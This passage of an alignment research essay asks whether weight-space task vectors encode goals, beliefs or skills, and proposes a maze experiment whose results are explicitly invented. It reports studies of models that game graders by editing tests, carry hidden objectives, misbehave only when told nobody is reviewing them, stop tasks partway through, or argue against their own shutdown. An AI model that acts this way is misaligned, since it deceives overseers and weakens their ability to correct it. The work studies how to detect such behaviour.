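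On short Python tasks, every copy favoured the party it was trained to favour. The grader's copy had an 81-point gap against users on list comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the users' copy favoured the grader very slightly on average. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that this copy had learned its preference least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method detected the direction of the change but would have misidentified which party the copy favoured.

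Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent test. It had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding problems until the model learned to cheat by editing the tests that decided its reward. For list comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original model and 86 points in the cheating one. Similar training on Kimi K2.5 raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately reported that gpt-oss-120b developed stronger reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

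The gpt-oss-120b result is some of the best evidence so far that a weight change can carry something like a goal. The difference between the cheating model's weights and the original's is the kind of vector task arithmetic uses. Redwood's training rewarded passing tests, and Højmark and colleagues' documents never mentioned the cheating methods, yet the trained model became far more responsive to the grader's preferences in coding style. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain that. But Højmark and colleagues didn't subtract this vector or add it to another model, so the result doesn't show that one could add or remove the goal separately from everything else the training changed.

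Højmark and colleagues' own fine-tuning, which was meant to change only a belief, also weakened the planted preferences. Before training on the documents, the three copies with planted preferences acted for their chosen party in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in 37% to 46%, still about three times as often as they acted for either other party. The researchers acknowledge that they did not broadly compare the models' behavior on unrelated prompts before and after training.

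They also needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed. On complicated tasks, the models didn't always use what they had learned. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. More capable models may also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

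### A fourth explanation for an edit

Ordinary fine-tuning on the documents changed o3's weights, so each change is a task vector by Ilharco and colleagues' definition. The dataset is a collection of invented documents, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts their words. Before this training, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Adding the vector from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty cut that rate to 9%.

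If Højmark and colleagues are right, the model was trying to satisfy its grader all along, and the vector changed what it thought the grader wanted. The model could still use the forbidden tool, and nothing suggests that its actions had stopped matching its decisions. An engineer who saw only those two rates might instead conclude that the vector had given the model a better goal, and call it an honesty vector. So a change of belief is a fourth possible explanation for a change in behaviour after a weight edit, along with changes of goal, competence and output mapping.

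The difference matters because a model that keeps promises only to satisfy the grader may start breaking them again when it learns that the grader has changed or is gone.

The same explanation could apply to some of the earlier edits. Zheng and colleagues' strictly and loosely rewarded coding models may both have aimed to pass the tests but expected inputs of different sizes. Moving away from the loosely rewarded model would then have strengthened the expectation of large inputs, which could also explain the faster programs.

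Slocum and colleagues' tests suggest that one could recognise a changed belief by asking questions whose answers don't affect the goal. The false belief about gravity in their tests even affected a model's estimate of how likely people are to find planets around other stars. A model that had only acquired a new goal would have little reason to change such an estimate. One could ask the promise-breaking model which of two answers a grader would score higher, when neither answer was its own.

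Correcting the belief is a less reliable test. Slocum and colleagues told their models they had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the false claim for four turns. Beliefs that were not too implausible mostly survived both. A model that keeps misbehaving after someone tells it the truth may therefore still be acting on a false belief. This also weakens the test suggested earlier for emergent misalignment, which was to tell the model the user wants safe advice.

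Beliefs may be hard to edit cleanly. Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights to replace one stated fact with another. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of what the model said about a subject without producing a coherent belief. So an edit that seems to have changed a belief may have changed only some of the model's answers.

### Models with planted objectives

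When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check whether a test finds it. Even then, the objective may consist largely of beliefs. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines a copy of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing game, in which investigators try to discover what a model has been trained to pursue. The model's makers had trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide this. Comparing the model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning revealed words related to at least a third of the claims.

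*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes using small LoRA add-ons to plant three objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert. Suppressing related features in the activations cut the rate at which the models showed these objectives from 100% to 0%. This edit has the same limits as the maze experiment because it also acted on activations. It may also have only stopped the models from mentioning the dessert.

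Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested an intervention on weights. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. For example, one copy stopped partway through its tasks, and another argued against its own shutdown. For each copy, they trained a control on the same prompts to always behave well. Ten methods of provoking bad behaviour without the trigger failed to distinguish the copies from the controls.

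Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on open examples of the bad behaviour, but let training change only a random fraction p of the weights in question. They compared the result with unrestricted training:

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

When p was 5%, the models that already had the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls after 100 steps. When p was much smaller, none of the models learned anything, and when training could change all the weights, the controls caught up. Four of the five models also recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour at 5%, but not the behaviours planted in the others.

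The method also distinguished seven models from the Qwen3-14B model they came from. The seven are part of *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models trained to hide and deny certain behaviours. The training examples in this test were only related to the hidden behaviour. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

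This is in effect a relearning test that restricts which weights can change. The restriction might make a difference between models last longer than it did in Wang and colleagues' robot test, where the edited policy's initial advantage disappeared within 500 steps. Researchers could subtract a task vector from a language model, then compare how easily limited training produces the behaviour in the edited model and in a model that never had it.

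Kane and colleagues don't report how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or wrongly detects one. An auditor also needs to know what to look for to write the examples. The method detects tendencies but doesn't identify their causes. The copy that argued against its own shutdown did so in written answers and had no chance to prevent a shutdown. It may have wanted to keep running, or it may have learned to write that kind of argument whenever the prompt said that nobody was checking.

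## What experiment would tell an edited goal from an edited competence or output mapping?

Researchers could deliberately change a goal, a skill, an output mapping and a belief in a small simulated agent. They would then know what each change looks like before interpreting a vector whose effect is unknown. In the experiment proposed here, the agent is a mouse that learns to find things in mazes by reinforcement learning. A network like the one Mini and colleagues studied, with 3.5 million weights, should be large enough.

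### The maze and the copies

Most levels contain a piece of cheese and a bottle of water in separate rooms. Picking up either one ends the level, and every step reduces the reward by 0.01. The mouse sees the whole floor plan, but in some levels it can't see what is in a room until it goes in. In those levels, a blue flag at the start means that the cheese is in the east and the water in the west, and a red flag means the opposite. In other levels the rooms have glass walls. A few levels have no objects, only an exit to reach, and some floors have moving belts that carry the mouse along.

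The base agent earns 0.85 for either object, so it learns to recognise and reach both without preferring either. Researchers then fine-tune pairs of copies that differ in one respect and, in each pair, subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.

| Vector | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Earns 1 for water and 0.7 for cheese | Earns 1 for cheese and 0.7 for water |
| Skill | Meets crates that it can push aside | Meets crates that never move |
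| Output mapping | Its signals for east and west work the wrong way round | Its signals work normally |
| Belief | The flags mean the opposite of what they used to | The flags mean what they always did |

One badly chosen level would make all four vectors look like goal vectors. Suppose the flag is blue, the cheese is 50 steps east, and the water is 60 steps west by the corridor, or 15 if the mouse pushes a crate aside. A mouse that prefers cheese and can't push crates should go east, because the cheese is worth 0.50 to it (1 − 0.50) and the water only 0.10 (0.70 − 0.60).

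Adding the goal vector should send the mouse west for the water. So should adding the skill vector, because the short cut raises the water's value to 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. With the output-mapping vector, the mouse signals east but moves west. With the belief vector, it goes west expecting to find the cheese there, then stays with the water because the cheese is 110 steps away and no longer worth the trip. An experimenter who counted only trips west would therefore mistake the other three edits for goal edits.

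### Matching the training

Subtracting a copy with the opposite preference, as with Liang and colleagues' preference vectors, should cancel much of what both copies learned, such as a general improvement at mazes. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) mentions a similar method, contrastive weight steering, which builds directions in weight space from opposing behaviours.

The two goal copies could still learn different skills if one practised longer routes. To prevent this, each level for the water copy should have a matching level for the cheese copy, with the same walls but with the objects and the flag colour exchanged, so that when one copy has to walk west to the water, the other has to walk west to the cheese. Both copies then practise nearly the same movements, and what they learn about walls and corridors should largely cancel. Before computing the vector, researchers should check that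 the copies are equally good at reaching the exit and using belts.

The other three pairs can't be this symmetrical because one copy in each has little or nothing new to learn. This asymmetry matters less because these vectors only serve as examples of known changes.

The water copy must also learn to pursue water, not something that usually accompanies it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study when training fails to separate two such goals. They call a level "distinguishing" if the best behaviour for the wrong goal can score badly on the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training reaches an average score within ε of the best possible. They prove that if at most a fraction ε of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level can still meet that standard.

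If the water were in the west in 99% of levels, for example, a copy that always went west could come within 0.01 of the best average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the coin agent improved a great deal when just 2% of its coins were moved. But levels that distinguish the two are easy to make in a simulator, so the water should be equally common in every part of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score made the wrong goal less likely, though it did not always prevent it.

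### A skill the vector has never met

The most important test uses a skill that the mouse learns separately from the vector. The experimenter first teaches a mouse that prefers cheese to use tunnels. Each tunnel has two ends of the same colour, and a mouse that enters one end comes out at the other. All the tunnel training uses cheese. The experimenter then adds the goal vector and puts the mouse in a new maze where the cheese and the water are in closed glass rooms, each with its own tunnel. The entrance to the water's tunnel is on the far side of the maze, so the mouse has to walk away from the water to get to the entrance.

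If the vector carries a goal, the mouse should work out which tunnel leads to the water and take it. The vector can't have supplied this skill, because neither goal copy ever saw a tunnel. Jumping over pits would be a worse skill to test, because a mouse that always walked towards water and always jumped at the edge of a pit would pass without choosing a means to an end.

Psychologists use a related test on rats, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. A rat first learns to get food pellets with one action, such as pressing a lever, and sugar solution with another, such as pulling a chain. The experimenters then let it eat or drink as much as it wants of one of them. A rat acting on a goal should at once do less of the action that produced that food, while a rat acting from habit should carry on as before. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways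 differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, the choice test takes place without any food, so the rats can't learn the new values by trial and error. For the same reason, the mouse's weights should stay fixed during every test.

The choice of which cheese mouse to edit also matters. Let θ_W and θ_C be the weights of the water and cheese copies, so that τ = θ_W − θ_C, and let δ be the change due to the tunnel training. If that training started from θ_C itself, adding the vector would give

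θ_C + δ + τ = θ_W + δ

so the cheese copy's weights would cancel exactly. In practice, people would want to use a vector on a network that had nothing to do with making it. The tunnel training should therefore start from a second cheese copy, θ_C′, trained with a different random seed. The edited weights are then θ_W + δ + (θ_C′ − θ_C), and the edit has to work despite the differences between the two training runs.

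### What each explanation predicts

The other tests help rule out specific explanations. New layouts with glass walls and no crates test whether the mouse still goes to the water when it can see both objects and has no new short cut. Levels with only an exit serve as a control task. Another test changes the dynamics by placing belts behind two doorways to carry the mouse across, so that the west door leads to the east room. The base agent has used belts, but the goal copies are fine-tuned without them.

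A mouse with consistent goals should also make consistent trade-offs. Under the water copy's rewards, water is worth 0.3 more than cheese and each step subtracts 0.01, so the mouse should accept up to 30 extra steps to get water, whether they come from a detour, a slow belt or a distant tunnel. A real network may not follow this rule exactly. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, how strongly cheese attracted the network depended partly on its straight-line distance, so a mouse trained directly to prefer water is a better standard than exactly 30 steps. Making consistent trade-offs is a stricter requirement than choosing water in every test, much as Agarwal and Choudhury's third pair of values was a stricter test than the two pairs their models had learned.

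The last test subtracts the vector from the base agent, which has no preference. In the table, a "water routine" means the vector makes the mouse fetch water, but only by methods that were available when researchers made the vector.

| Test | New goal | Water routine | Crate skill | Reversed directions | Mistaken belief about rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen level | Goes west | Goes west | Goes west | Goes west | Goes west |
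| New layout, objects in view, no crates | Takes water | Takes water | Takes cheese | Turns the wrong way | Takes cheese |
| Only an exit | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it | Turns the wrong way | Reaches it |
| Belts that swap the rooms | Takes water | Takes water if the routine covers belts | Takes cheese | Arrives in the water's room | Takes cheese if both are in view |
| Water and cheese by separate tunnels | Takes the water's tunnel | Doesn't take the water's tunnel | Takes the cheese's tunnel | Often misses both | Takes the cheese's tunnel |
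| Extra steps | Up to about 30 for water, by any route | About 30 for water, but not by tunnel | About 30 for cheese | No stable number | About 30 for cheese |
| Vector subtracted from the base agent | Prefers cheese | Fetches cheese by familiar methods | No preference | Hard to predict | No preference |

The tunnels are the clearest way to distinguish a new goal from a water routine, since the two could look the same on familiar ground. Swapping the rooms does little to identify reversed directions, because a mouse that signals west for the cheese moves east, and the belt carries it to the water. The reversal can be seen at the exit.

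The table omits relearning because all of these explanations allow quick relearning, as the example of the robot's drawer showed. A relearning test would still be useful if the edited mouse stopped using tunnels even for cheese. The test should then compare it with a similar cheese mouse that has never learned tunnels.

### A mouse with its goal written down

If no vector passes, the tests may be too hard, so researchers also need a mouse whose goal they know they can edit. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney et al., 2016) describes a suitable design. It represents each event by a list of features φ and calculates reward as φ · w, where w lists how much each feature is worth. In the maze, the features could be cheese collected, water collected and steps taken. A mouse that prefers cheese would have w = (1, 0.7, −0.01).

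The agent also learns successor features, ψ. These are the totals of each feature that it expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows some policy π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here γ reduces the weight of later events. The value of the action is then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The goal is in w, and the knowledge of what follows from each action is in ψ. Barreto and colleagues call a setting of w a "task" and remark that their tasks differ essentially in the agent's goal. Changing the task therefore changes the goal here, unlike in task arithmetic.

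In the badly chosen level, now without the crate and with γ = 1, the mouse is at the fork and knows two policies, one that fetches cheese and one that fetches water. Starting in the wrong direction adds two steps.

| Policy and first move | Expected cheese, water, steps | Value with w = (1, 0.7, −0.01) | Value with w = (0.7, 1, −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch cheese, first move east | 1, 0, 50 | **0.50** | 0.20 |
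| Fetch cheese, first move west | 1, 0, 52 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Fetch water, first move east | 0, 1, 62 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Fetch water, first move west | 0, 1, 60 | 0.10 | **0.40** |

The mouse makes the first move with the highest value under any policy it knows, a rule that Barreto and colleagues call generalized policy improvement. It goes east with the first w and west with the second. The vector from the first setting to the second is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and all the other weights stay the same. If we add λ times this vector to the first w, the mouse will accept 60λ − 30 extra steps for water. This number rises from −30 at λ = 0, meaning 30 extra steps for cheese, through zero at λ = 0.5 to 30 at λ = 1. A real goal vector might show a similar gradual change.

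The same table shows the method's main limitation. Suppose the mouse had learned only the policy that fetches cheese. After the change of w, going east would be worth 0.20 and going west 0.18, so it would still go east. Its ψ is calculated on the assumption that it will fetch the cheese whatever it does first, and changing w doesn't correct that assumption. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward an agent can lose in such cases, which grows with the distance between the new w and the nearest one it has practised. For this change, with γ = 0.95, the bound is about 24, which is too loose to be useful because no level is worth more than 1.

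If this mouse learned to use tunnels only while fetching cheese, its policy for fetching water would still ignore them. It could therefore fail the tunnel test even though researchers know exactly where its goal is. A second control should plan with a learned model of the maze, as PlaNet does. Once that model includes tunnels, the control can use them to pursue whatever goal its reward part specifies.

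People may share some of this inflexibility. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants learned two sequences of pictures, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They later saw only the second halves, with either the final rewards or the paths to them swapped, and then had to choose between the two starting pictures. They adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when the rewards were swapped. Failing a test with new dynamics is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no goal.

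### Controls and records

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including the training of the copies, with at least five random seeds, because Wang and colleagues' drawer vectors varied a lot with the order of the training data. As controls, they should also add random vectors that match the goal vector's length in every layer. Another useful control is the difference between two cheese copies trained with different seeds, which has the structure of a real training change but should carry no preference for water.

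They should choose λ using one set of plain-floor levels and no tunnel levels, then report results only from other levels. A reasonable choice is the smallest value that sends the mouse to the water in at least 80% of levels while it still reaches the exit in at least 90%. Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests 20 times, and by their calculation, zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. With 200 runs, that upper limit falls to about 2%.

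Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting every control task separately, along with the worst result. When averaging how much the edits preserved, they would exclude edits that failed to change the target, because a vector that does nothing preserves everything and would make the method look less damaging than it is.

A success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so for each failed run researchers should record which object the mouse took, which tunnels it entered, how often it walked into walls and where it ended up. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully past obstacles and collected repeated penalties.

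Beliefs are harder to record. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to decode a language model's map of a grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. A similar decoder could show whether an edited mouse's map puts the cheese where the water is. An edit may also change how the network stores its map, so researchers should first check the decoder on mice with the belief vector, where they already know what it should find.

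### A worked verdict

The following results are invented. Each percentage is an average over five seeds, with 200 levels per seed. The last row is for a cheese mouse that already knew tunnels and then learned to prefer water through ordinary fine-tuning on plain floors without tunnels.

| Mouse | Takes water in new layouts | Reaches the exit | Takes water when belts swap the rooms | Takes the water's tunnel |
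|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited cheese mouse | 6% | 98% | 7% | 5% |
| With a random vector | 9% | 93% | 11% | 6% |
| With the goal vector | 88% | 95% | 81% | 24% |
| Trained directly to prefer water | 94% | 98% | 90% | 85% |

Suppose the researchers had decided in advance that the vector must close at least three-quarters of the gap between the random vector and direct training. It would pass in new layouts, where it closes (88 − 9)/(94 − 9), or 93%, of the gap, and with the belts, where it closes 89%. It would fail with the tunnels, where it closes 23%. Across the five seeds, the tunnel results range from 15% to 33% for the goal vector and from 78% to 91% for direct training, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the difference.

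The mouse took the water in plain view, so a mistaken belief about the rooms can't explain its choice. The crate skill can't explain it either, because those levels had no crates. The mouse also reached the exit 95% of the time, which it would not have done with reversed directions. The goal copies' fine-tuning didn't include any belts, so the belt results show that the vector did more than teach a few routes.

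In most of the failed tunnel runs, the mouse stood against the glass nearest the water until time ran out (61% of all tunnel levels). In the rest, it took the tunnel to the cheese (11%) or wandered (4%). When the only object was cheese at the end of a tunnel, the same mouse took the tunnel in 93% of levels. It was still drawn to the water and could still use tunnels, but it usually didn't take a tunnel to reach the water.

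A mouse built on successor features might also fail the tunnel test because its tunnel skill belonged to its policy for fetching cheese. Direct training on plain floors would not have removed that limitation, but in these results it produced a mouse that took tunnels to water, so the network could use its tunnel skill for a new goal.

We would conclude that this vector encodes a water routine that relies on the mouse's older abilities. It doesn't encode a goal in the strict sense, because the mouse doesn't use all the means it has to reach the water. If the last figure for the goal vector had been 80% instead of 24%, the same reasoning would have favoured a goal, at least in this kind of agent.

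### Objections

**Goals may be only patterns in behaviour.** On Dennett's view, there may be no separate thing inside the mouse for a vector to carry. The experiment still makes sense on that view, because it tests whether "gets water" or "gets cheese" better predicts what the mouse does, including in mazes unlike its training. MEG could score both candidates. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances may help separate true goals from ones that only fit its usual behaviour, and the belts and tunnels are changes of this kind. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the maze, so the experiment should score the edited and unedited mice from the same set of squares.

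Passing the test wouldn't be enough for someone who thinks of a goal as an internal part of the network. Behaviour can't rule out every perverse combination of planner and reward, and a mouse could pass because many small changes in its weights happened to work together. But a pass would justify looking inside the network for whatever ranks water above cheese and checking whether the vector changes it.

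A mouse may not resemble a language model, which seriously limits what the maze experiment can show. A language model is trained on text about many goals, follows instructions and can play characters, and none of this is true of the mouse. Even if the tests work in the maze, that would not show that the vector from training on insecure code carries a goal. But if the tests can't identify changes that researchers made to a mouse on purpose, people should not trust similar tests on a system whose changes they don't understand.

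Researchers could next give a language model the same mazes as text. Small mazes would be a sensible start, because in Arghal and colleagues' experiments 97% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids, compared with 79% on 15 × 15 grids. The prompt shouldn't name a preferred object, or the goal could come from the instruction instead of the weights. The objects should also have meaningless names, because the model would already have associations with cheese and water. When Arghal and colleagues offered the model two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. They suspect that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

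**A failed edit does not show that goals are inseparable from skills.** In the invented results, ordinary fine-tuning gave the mouse a new goal and left its tunnel skill intact, so some change to the weights could do both, even though adding the vector did not. The method of combining weights may be the reason. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports that existing merging methods work less well than they could on task vectors from reinforcement learning, because of those vectors' properties. Before concluding that the network can't separate the goal from the skill, researchers should try several values of λ, scale the vector separately in each layer, and use merging methods designed for reinforcement learning.

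The case against separable goals would be stronger if direct training failed too. Suppose a mouse trained to prefer water on plain floors never used tunnels to reach it, even though it still used them for cheese. Its tunnel skill would then seem tied to cheese, whichever of the two methods changed its preference. But that might be because the mouse learned to use tunnels with only one reward. Teaching a mouse to use tunnels for several kinds of food, then testing it on water, would show whether more varied training makes the skill available to a new goal.
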